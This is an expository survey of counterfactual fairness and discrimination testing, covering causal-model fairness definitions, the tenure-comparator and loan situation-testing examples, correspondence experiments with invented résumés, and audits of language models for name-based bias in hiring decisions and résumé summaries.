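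Russell, Kusner and colleagues considered this problem in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). They showed that each new causal model adds constraints, until the only predictor that is exactly fair under all of them gives everyone the same output. They therefore proposed approximate fairness, which limits the change in output to a small amount, ε, under each model. In the example above, X + 7.5A changes by only 2.5 under either explanation. A regulator could accept it without deciding which explanation was true, as long as one of them was.

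*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) provides tools for estimating how much unmeasured confounding (unrecorded common causes) of a given strength could reduce a predictor's fairness in the worst case. Even when the confounding was strong, predictors built to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than ordinary predictors, with or without the protected attribute. This is a reason to try the method when the causal model is uncertain, but the tester still has to guess how strong the confounding is.

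Valério and colleagues measured how far the choice of graph can change an audit. Their program searches the data for plausible causal graphs that satisfy any rules an expert supplies, and repeats the audit under each. They trained three classifiers on an artificial data set with an attribute A and two features, without using A as an input. When the only rule was that A comes before the features, changing A from 0 to 1 turned 58–60% of negative predictions positive, on average. When they also forbade an arrow from A to the first feature, the figure fell below 1%. With no rules, the average was about 21%, but the 95% intervals ran from zero to at least 60%.

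They also audited classifiers that predict reoffending from the COMPAS court records without using race. Under the rule that race, age and sex can affect other features but not the reverse, changing white defendants to Black ones turned 27–42% of their "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. On the Adult census data, the audit found no clear discrimination until it applied such a rule, and then it found strong evidence of unfairness to women.

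The intervals around the COMPAS figures are narrow (41.7–42.3% for one classifier), but they cover only uncertainty about the causal graph. The method also assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, and neither assumption is safe for criminal records.

### The dispute over equal group rates

The causal model requires many assumptions, so replacing the procedure with a group test would be convenient. Rosenblatt and Witter argued that this is nearly possible because counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of outputs in every group.

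One half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair model gives Black and white applicants the same average output if background factors have the same distribution in both groups. Such a model gives Black applicants the same average output that it would have given them had they been white. Because the background factors are distributed the same way, this is also the average output that white applicants actually receive. The same reasoning applies to the whole distribution of outputs.

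*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Berkeley, assuming no hidden cause affects both sex and the other variables. Unequal admission rates would then be enough to show that the university violated the original definition. But the Berkeley figures were misleading because of those same rates.

The other half of the argument is that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor whose outputs have the same distribution in each group, and they define the background factor as the output itself. Changing race does not change this factor, so the predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

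Ricardo Silva, one of the four creators of counterfactual fairness, rejected this step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. Suppose two Black applicants score 40 and 50, two white applicants score 50 and 60, and a school admits the higher scorer in each group. The admission rates are equal. If being white would have added 10 points to each Black applicant's score, the school's rule is counterfactually fair. But if the applicant with 40 would have scored 60 and the one with 50 would still have scored 50, the rule is not counterfactually fair, because the second applicant would have been rejected if white.

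Both stories fit the four scores, and more data would not help choose between them, because nobody can observe the same person's score under two races. Silva works through a version with bell-shaped distributions, in which a person's expected standing in the other group depends on the correlation between her two possible scores. If the correlation is 1, someone one standard deviation above her own group's average would also be one standard deviation above average in the other group. If it is 0.5, her expected standing there is only half a standard deviation above average.

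Rosenblatt and Witter said they were free to choose the causal model after seeing the predictor. Read that way, their result holds, but it doesn't help a regulator who has already chosen a model for other reasons. The first half of the result can also fail. In the example where race causes only half of a 10-point gap, X + 5A is counterfactually fair, but the groups' averages still differ by 5 points. Silva accepts that this half holds in the simple case without such complications.

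The law school study is close to that simple case, since both of its models assume background factors independent of race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter tried a much simpler method on the same data that needs no causal model. They adjusted the Full predictor's outputs so that each student's standing among all students matched her standing within her own group of race and sex. Two versions of this method had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, about the same as the causal predictors.

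Their results also provide evidence against the original model behind Fair Add, in which race and sex only add a fixed amount to each score. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that such a model implies equal distributions across groups, which can be tested against data. In the rerun, Fair Add's predictions differed between groups far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), while Fair K's did not (p = 0.95).

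Methods that give similar results for groups can still rank individuals differently. In a sample of 40 Black men, the simple method ranked the men in the same order as the Full predictor, but the causal predictors changed the order substantially. Rosenblatt and Witter consider the reordering a defect, because a student who did better than another under the same unfair conditions should stay ahead. Silva replies that test scores and grades predict first-year results so weakly that rankings will vary between reasonable predictors.

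*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats some influences, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, as luck that could have turned out differently in the counterfactual. If the remaining background factor can be recovered from the data, counterfactual fairness requires only that predictions have the same distribution across protected groups among people who share the same value of that factor. This is a stricter group test, and it still requires a causal model to identify the factor.

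*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions and explains why the extra strictness matters. A university could equalise admission rates for men and women by accepting only those women who had faced few barriers. The university would pass the ordinary group test without correcting for the barriers that any particular woman had faced.

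### Consequences for admissions

Counterfactual fairness can also make decisions worse for the people it is meant to help. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 college applicants. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities, and therefore less preparation and lower test scores. The college saw only race and test score, and it valued both graduation and diversity. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission.

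Each applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of her possible counterparts in the other group. Suppose the highest chance anyone has is 0.9. That applicant's counterparts must average 0.9, and none can have more, so they all have exactly 0.9. If a change of race could lead to any score, her counterparts include everyone in the other group. Applying the same reasoning to any of them shows that everyone in her own group has a chance of 0.9 too. Adding age to the data, as a feature unrelated to race, would let the college select by age but still not by test score.

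Nilforoshan and colleagues proved more generally that, for almost every possible population, another policy would produce both more graduates and more diversity. Anyone who cares only about those two results should prefer it. Someone who objects to race affecting a decision at all might still accept fewer graduates and less diversity, though probably not if that meant admitting students by lottery.

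The proof has an exception that covers the linear example. If race shifts every score by the same amount, each applicant has a single counterpart, and the college can set cut-offs that differ by that amount, for example by admitting everyone whose X + 10A is at least 60. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects of race to vary much more between people. The lottery result also depends on the college seeing only race and test scores. If it could measure preparation that race does not affect, it could select on that.

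Silva also worries about students whom a fair predictor admits. The prediction removes the effect of past barriers, but similar barriers may continue after a student enrols, and she bears the consequences if she fails. The same applies to a business owner who gets a loan and then loses customers to prejudice. Silva proposes sharing the applicant's risk, for example through public funds that back such loans or easier transfers between university programmes.

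## A tenure dispute and the choice of a comparable person

Someone who claims discrimination usually has to name a similar person, called the comparator, who fared better. The comparator can be real or hypothetical. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, use an invented case to show how much the choice of comparator matters. A university grants tenure purely on the number of papers a researcher has published. It refuses Clara, who has 12, and she claims sex discrimination. It also refused Mike, who has 12, but recently gave tenure to Vincent, who has 18.

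If we compare Clara with Mike, her claim fails, because a man with the same record was also denied tenure. But Clara is a mother, and mothers in academia tend to lose more research time to childcare than fathers do. Suppose she published six fewer papers because of this difference. Without it she would have had 18, so Vincent is the better match, and his tenure supports her claim.

Comparing Clara with Mike amounts to a paired test on sex, and a rule that counts only papers always passes it. Comparing her with Vincent follows the logic of counterfactual fairness. Let d measure the distance between two people's unprotected features, and let ε be the largest distance that still counts as similar. Mike qualifies because d(Clara, Mike) ≤ ε. For Vincent, a model g computes what Clara's features would have been if she were a man, and the condition becomes d(g(Clara), Vincent) ≤ ε. If sex had no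 effect on publications, g would leave Clara's features unchanged and the same men would qualify under both conditions.

As with Bob's income, the result depends on the size of the assumed effect. If the university requires 15 papers, Clara's claim succeeds only if the adjustment is at least three papers. Someone also has to decide who the male Clara would be. If he had children too, he might also have lost some research time, so the adjustment should cover only the difference between a mother's loss and a father's.

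Alvarez and Ruggieri consider a comparator like Mike useful for finding direct discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate treatment, and one like Vincent suited to indirect discrimination, the counterpart to disparate impact. Even with Vincent as the comparator, Clara would only have enough evidence to require the university to respond. The university could still win by showing that its criterion has a legitimate goal and is proportionate.

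### Whether race or sex can change alone

Both comparators assume that it makes sense to change someone's sex and then ask what happens to everything else. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the equivalent assumption about race. Her objection is about what race is. It doesn't rest on the impossibility of changing a person's race just before a job interview, which a tester can get around by inventing applicants.

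Most social scientists think that slavery, colonisation, segregated schools and housing, and immigration law created racial categories. Kohler-Hausmann infers that the social relations and meanings attached to race are part of what it is, much as a wine glass's molecular structure is part of what makes it fragile. Race therefore couldn't change while everything else about a person stayed the same, as freckles could. A tester who tries to change race while holding those relations and meanings fixed changes only a marker, such as skin colour or a name, rather than isolating "race alone". The marker matters only because of the meanings the tester tried to remove.

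Even matching two applicants' qualifications is difficult. Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant each list a high school diploma. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may assume that the two diplomas represent different educations. The tester could give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but that might prompt other assumptions. In Kohler-Hausmann's example for sex, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. The skirt means something different on each, so whether rejecting the man is discrimination depends on what dress an employer may fairly expect of men and women.

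*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to causal graphs, so it applies to Vincent as well as Mike. In the Berkeley admissions case, researchers draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. They assume modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change without disturbing the others. They can then imagine sending every applicant to the mathematics department while "sex" keeps its ordinary meaning.

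Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. On this view, the expectation that mothers will look after children helps define what it is to be a woman in Clara's society. A model that removes the expectation changes the category itself, so it doesn't show what Clara would be like with just one cause removed.

A counterfactual can also be true without settling whether anyone did wrong. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert described an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission and calculated that his chance would exceed 36% if Harvard treated him as white, 75% if as Hispanic and 95% if as African American. Kohler-Hausmann grants the differences for the sake of argument, but points out that they don't answer the moral question. She defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing an aspect of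 a social category in a morally objectionable way. To apply that definition, we need an account of the category and a view of what fairness requires.

She still accepts that paired tests with job applicants can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment. If a program's output changes when a tester edits the race field, the program uses that field, whatever race is. The objection is weaker against that conclusion than against calling the change "the effect of race" or treating a pass as proof that the decision was fair.

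Alvarez and Ruggieri complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative to the counterfactual model. She and Hu do propose diagrams of the features that make up a social group, which researchers could use to ask how the group's meaning would change if those features changed. But a tenure committee couldn't use such a diagram to work out how many papers to compare with Clara's 12.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) sets out principles for stating the assumptions that researchers leave unspoken when they use counterfactuals about society, partly to make researchers aware of the harm such reasoning can do. Clara's committee, for example, would have to say whether the imagined man had been male from birth, whether he had children and whether he worked in the same field.

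### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, shift attention from a person's actual race or sex to what a decision-maker perceives. The experiment's subject is then the tenure committee, not Clara, and the tester changes only the sex the committee sees on her file. Greiner suggests in a blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, that the treatment starts when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. A tester may hold fixed anything that came before that moment, including Clara's publications, but anything that comes after could be a result of the perception.

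Kohler-Hausmann describes a case where this timing mattered. The US Justice Department had accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to compare warnings, citations and arrests. The judge objected that the expert hadn't accounted for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the police. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for that behaviour could hide discrimination, because the officers had already seen the drivers, and a driver's ethnicity could have influenced both the encounter and what the officer wrote about it.

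This reply supports tests in which the tester controls a cue at a known moment, such as a race field that a program reads or a name on an otherwise identical résumé. It doesn't help Clara, who lost the papers before the committee opened her file, because the file would still list 12 papers if it had a man's name on it. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Greiner and Rubin write that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

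Critics also doubt that a tester can change perceived race and nothing else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving their other relevant features. For example, a new name on a résumé may change what an employer thinks the diploma is worth. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to separate dislike of a group from beliefs about its members, but less so for a regulator who forbids discrimination on either basis, because an employer who discounts a diploma because of the name has still treated the applicant differently.

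### Changing one element of race

Sen and Wasow (2016) reply differently in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. They treat race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can change separately, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. A test that changes one element supports a conclusion about that element. If an employer rejects a résumé only when the tester changes the name, the tester can conclude that the employer responded to the name without having to define "race alone".

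This supports tests of single cues and proxies, including the edit to Mara's postcode under Rule B. It doesn't justify adding up the results, since a model might ignore a name and a postcode separately but respond to the combination. It might help Clara a little, because researchers could study how many more papers mothers publish when a university provides childcare, which is something the university can change.

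Kohler-Hausmann replies that an element's effects may depend on the rest of the bundle. She discusses a proposal to estimate the gap in health that would remain if Black families had the same distribution of income and social status as white families, and asks why race would have the same relationship to health in such a different society. This is a serious problem for predictions about a transformed society, but it matters much less for a test that changes the name on one résumé and leaves society as it is.

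### Comparing the complainant's neighbours

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, apply the second kind of comparison to large sets of decisions. They adapt situation testing, which checks how a decision-maker treated several people similar to the complainant, some from her own group and some from the other. Looking at several people helps to show whether her experience fits a pattern. For a woman who complains about a loan decision, their method works as follows:

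1. Use a causal model to build her counterfactual, the record she would have had as a man.
2. Find the k women whose records are closest to her actual record.
3. Find the k men whose records are closest to her counterfactual record.
4. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's, and flag any positive difference as possible discrimination.
5. Check whether the difference is statistically significant.

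Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where it searches for men whose records are close to her actual record. Both methods measure distance by dividing the difference in each numerical feature by that feature's range in the data, then averaging across features.

If p is the women's rejection rate and q is the men's, the difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.645√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/k]. Suppose k is 15 and the bank rejects nine of the women and three of the men. The difference is 0.40 and the threshold is about 0.27, so the result is significant.

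Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. In the simulation, being a woman lowers an applicant's salary by $15,000 on average and also reduces her account balance. The bank ignores sex and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that the bank rejected 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. Replacing the women's records with their counterfactuals lowered the women's rejection rate to 38.7%.

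The second trial used the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues had studied, with a similar causal model. An invented admissions rule combines grades and LSAT scores, does not use race or sex, and admits 2.3% of applicants. The table shows how many people each method flagged, with the number of statistically significant cases in brackets.

| Decision and attribute | Neighbours per group (k) | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
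|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 15 | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Loans, sex | 100 | 107 (85) | 395 (383) |
| Admissions, race | 15 | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Admissions, race | 100 | 64 (47) | 400 (391) |
| Admissions, sex | 15 | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Admissions, sex | 100 | 258 (124) | 296 (221) |

With 15 neighbours, the counterfactual method flagged 16.8% of the women in the loan data, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary method. For sex in admissions, the two methods flagged almost the same number, and the ordinary one found a larger number of significant cases. Similar results are unsurprising if sex has as little effect on grades and LSAT scores as it did in Kusner and colleagues' fitted model, because a woman's counterfactual record is then close to her actual one.

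The ordinary method flagged 55 loan cases, which is odd because the bank ignores sex. Men with exactly the same finances as the women would have received the same decisions, so exact matching would have flagged nobody. In the flagged cases, the women's published average salary and balance give about $224,800 under the bank's formula, and the men's give about $227,900. The cut-off lies between these figures, so the flags probably come from imperfect matching. The significance test doesn't correct for imperfect matching or for mistakes in the causal model.

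The counterfactual method is weak in a different way, because its causal model already assumes that women's finances have suffered because of their sex. Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that the test can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Still, the test doesn't flag every woman. In their main example, a rejected applicant earns $35,000 and has less than $8,000 in her account. Under the model, she would have earned $50,796 and had $13,852 as a man. The bank's formula scores him at only about $120,000, so it would reject him too, and probably most men like him.

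Like Clara's university, the bank could still justify its criteria in court. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept this, but they think it is useful to show that salary isn't a neutral measure. They want the people involved to agree on the causal model beforehand, and they consider whether it is literally true secondary. That works only if both sides can agree, and Clara and her university would probably dispute how many papers she had lost.

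The number of people flagged also depends on k. As k grows, the neighbours eventually include every woman and every man in the data, and the method turns into a group test. In the loan simulation, the number of women flagged rose from 288 with 15 neighbours to 534 with 250. A tester should therefore fix k before seeing the results. Situation tests done without algorithms commonly use 30.

### Cases that pass the counterfactual test

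The method can flag a woman even if the decision about her would have been the same had she been a man. To study this, Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman to her group of female neighbours and her counterfactual to the male group. With k set at 15, they flagged 420 women in the loan data. The bank rejected 376 of them but would have approved them had they been men. The other 44 would have received the same decision either way, so the classifier was counterfactually fair to them. For one of these 44, the bank rejected half of the female group and none of the male group.

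In theory, this can happen when the bank rejects both the woman and her counterfactual, but he is closer to the cut-off and many men like him get loans. In the 44 cases, however, the male groups contain no rejections, so the bank approved each woman's counterfactual and must have approved her too. The flag shows that the bank often rejected women like her while approving men like her counterfactual, which might interest a regulator but is weak evidence that the bank wronged her.

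Alvarez and Ruggieri also looked at non-white women in the admissions data. With 15 neighbours, only eight had a case on both race and sex when the researchers tested the two separately. When they treated non-white women as a single group, 130 had a case. EU law recognises the first kind of claim but not the second, and Alvarez and Ruggieri see the result as evidence that it should recognise both. But among the women whom only the combined test flagged, the average gap in rejection rates was 70 percentage points for race alone and two points for sex alone, so many of them could probably have brought a claim based on race.

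## Matched résumés sent to employers and to language models

Clara had to find a comparator among the men her university had already assessed, but researchers testing an employer can invent both applicants and decide exactly how they differ. In a correspondence experiment, they randomly assign made-up applications names that suggest a race or sex, send them to real employers, and count the replies to see whether employers respond to the names. Researchers now do the same with language models, which can assess the same résumé under two names without the first assessment affecting the second.

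### Employers' replies to invented applicants

Earlier researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Even well-matched actors differ in ways an employer might notice, and they know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they behave. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending employers only résumés.

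Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, they gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people about each name and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people didn't recognise as Black.

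Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. Applicants with white names had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and those with Black names about 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance.

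Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is about 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the older experiment.

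Contact gaps varied widely between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce about one false alarm among them. Men and women had the same average contact rate, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the companies' sex gaps was 2.7 percentage points, larger than the average gap for race.

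Bertrand and Mullainathan's results for single advertisements also went in both directions. Employers favoured white names in 111 cases and Black names in 46, and treated the two equally in the other 1,166, mostly by calling nobody. The 46 cases don't establish that those employers preferred Black applicants, because the applicants for each job had different résumés, and sometimes the more appealing one had a Black name. The résumés differed because an employer who received the same one twice might become suspicious. Random assignment of names evens out these differences over 1,323 advertisements but not within one, so experiments on employers are poor at showing whether a particular decision would have changed, even though they measure average discrimination well.

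### What a name conveys besides race

Employers may also take a name as a sign of social class. To check this, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to look up, for each name, the share of mothers who had finished high school, which was 70% for Kenya and 31% for Latonya. If class explained the gap, résumés with names given by more educated mothers should have received more callbacks. They received slightly fewer in all four groups of race and sex, though none of the correlations was statistically significant.

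Employers, however, rely on their impressions of names rather than on birth records, and those impressions may be wrong. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about a set of 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents expected people with Black names to have less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and people with Hispanic names to have even less of both. When the researchers stated each person's education in one survey, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class, although the difference was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities.

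Kline and colleagues compared the contact rates of individual first names within each group of race and sex, and found no more variation than chance would produce. This suggests that employers mainly inferred race and sex from the names. The result doesn't rule out an effect of class, because an employer who assumed that everyone with a distinctively Black name was poor would also treat all those names alike.

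Names convey more than race and gender. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Language models can pick up some of these associations. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked small models which of two names better fitted a sentence. The models generally preferred more popular names, and names typical of the 1980s over those typical of the 2010s.

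Most Black parents don't choose distinctive first names (Gaddis, 2017), so these experiments test applicants whose names signal race unusually strongly. Other cues might produce different results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses.

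### Fourteen language models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted the experiment by Kline and colleagues to language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026). They built four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair have the same education, work history, age and sex, and differ only in their first and last names.

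The model receives one applicant at a time, along with the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement. It is instructed to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the applicant should get a phone interview. Gao and colleagues set every model to always give its most likely answer, which removes the randomness usually built into model responses.

The study covered fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for résumés with white-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-coded names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen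 models.

To measure the effect of sex, Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs on thirteen of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

The table gives the results for eight of the models. A positive gap favours white-coded or male names. The last column is the share of race pairs that received different decisions.

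| Model | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Race gap, points | Sex gap, points | Discordant race pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
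| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They suggest that developers' later training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its original text, first pushed models past equal treatment and then back towards it. There is strong evidence that recent models don't favour white names in this test, but the evidence for a trend is weaker because only one model represents 2023. The experiment also didn't test what caused the change.

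They also report that models which favour white names tend to favour men, but this pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across all thirteen models and slightly below zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

Kline and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 points in their experiment with large human employers, which is almost the same as the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues give the employers' gap as 1.6 points and write that the model's is larger. Even equal gaps can change an applicant's risk by different proportions. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, rejecting roughly 10% of those with Black-coded names and 8% of those with white-coded ones, so a Black-coded name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. The employers contacted far fewer people, and a Black-coded name raised the risk of hearing nothing from them by less than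 3%.

GPT-oss-120b's results are hard to interpret. It approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the sex test, although the instructions were the same, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### From discordant pairs to the average gap

As in the Themis tests, only discordant pairs, in which the model approves one applicant and rejects the other, contribute to the gap between approval rates. GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the white-coded applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded applicant in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

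McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If names made no difference on average, the discordant pairs should split about evenly, as coin tosses would. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is 509² divided by 1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so an even split is not a plausible explanation. (The four pairs built for the same advertisement aren't fully independent, but the result also holds when Gao and colleagues allow for that.)

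The causal discrimination score counts every pair in which the decision changed, in either direction, so it adds the two counts that the gap subtracts. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its decision in 953 + 443 = 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total.

GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, because its 871 decisions in favour of the white-coded name nearly cancel 904 in the other direction. McNemar's statistic is only 0.6. Yet changing the name changed the decision in 7.4% of its pairs, a larger share than for GPT-3.5-turbo. An audit that reported only approval rates by race would not detect these changes.

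GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case. In the race test it approved about 6,200 of the 48,048 applications, and 2,803 of those approvals (about 45%) went to an applicant whose double, with the same record and another name, was rejected. In the sex test, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only the man in 1,873 pairs and only the woman in 1,886. Approval rates for men and women therefore differed by just 0.03 percentage points, even though the decision changed with sex in 3,759 pairs.

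### Swapping one white name for another

These counts don't prove that race changed all those decisions. Each pair compares two particular people, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, and a model might have treated Emily Walsh and Anne Kelly differently too. Language models can also give different answers to the same file on different runs. Young and Matthews cite a test of a medical model that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs, although that model was using its ordinary random settings.

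A tester therefore needs two baselines. Running the same file twice measures how unstable the model is. Swapping one white name for another, and one Black name for another, measures how much it responds to names in general. Gao and colleagues report neither. Their average gaps are still fairly reliable, since random instability should affect both groups alike, but the discordant pairs are hard to interpret without these baselines.

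The second baseline helps isolate the gap between the model's yes rates for white and Black names. Suppose a model evaluates one applicant's file under many randomly chosen names and answers yes for a share p of the white names and a share q of the Black ones. Two white names get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and two Black names with probability 2q(1 − q). A white name and a Black name get different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which exceeds the average of the two same-race probabilities by (p − q)².

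If a model approves an applicant under 60% of white names and 40% of Black names, its decisions differ for 48% of same-race pairs of names and 52% of mixed-race pairs. Most of the disagreement in mixed-race pairs would therefore occur without a change of race, though someone who saw only those pairs might attribute all of it to race. If the model approved the applicant under half the names of each race, its decisions would still differ for half the mixed-race pairs, even though race made no difference.

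The baseline is more useful when averaged over applicants, because the values of p − q can cancel if the model favours white names for some applicants and Black names for others, but their squares can't. If same-race swaps also changed 7.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, the race of the name would have made no difference to any applicant's chances. If they changed only 3.4%, the four-point excess would equal that produced by a 20-point racial gap for every applicant, in one direction or the other. The published counts are consistent with both possibilities.

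Other audits suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models that search for suitable résumés could be as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to changes of race or gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless copy. One Claude model scored a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while a Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a name from any of the three groups. In both cases, the score depended on whether the résumé had a name as well as on the race the name suggested.

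### Nearly a million summaries

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) covers a less visible step in hiring, in which a language model summarises a résumé and a recruiter or another model reads the summary. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries of 1,073 artificial résumés matched to real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each sex in four racial or ethnic groups. The models summarised every version twice, which gave a baseline for how much summaries vary when the name stays the same.

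The first three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job. Changing the name hardly affected the facts and usually had little effect on the fourth sentence, but some changes to that sentence were large. In one example, for a chief executive's job, Llama mentioned an Asian woman's "ability to direct staff" and a Black man's "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", although both had the same résumé. A program that measures how far a text presents someone as taking charge scored the woman's sentence at 0.08 and the man's at 0.90.

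Nghiem and colleagues tested whether such wording affects decisions by asking two models to rate applicants from 1 to 10, with 6 as the passing score. If k of an applicant's eight versions pass, then k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs are discordant, meaning one version passes and the other fails. A single failure makes 25% of the pairs discordant. The table gives the average share of discordant pairs for summaries written by Gemma.

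| Rating model | Reads the résumé | Reads only the fourth sentence | Reads the whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

When the rating models read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of the summary, it gave no group a detectable advantage, but more pairs were discordant. A comparison of group averages alone would have shown an improvement. Most of the extra disagreement disappeared with the full summary, which is a practical reason to give recruiters the facts along with the evaluation.

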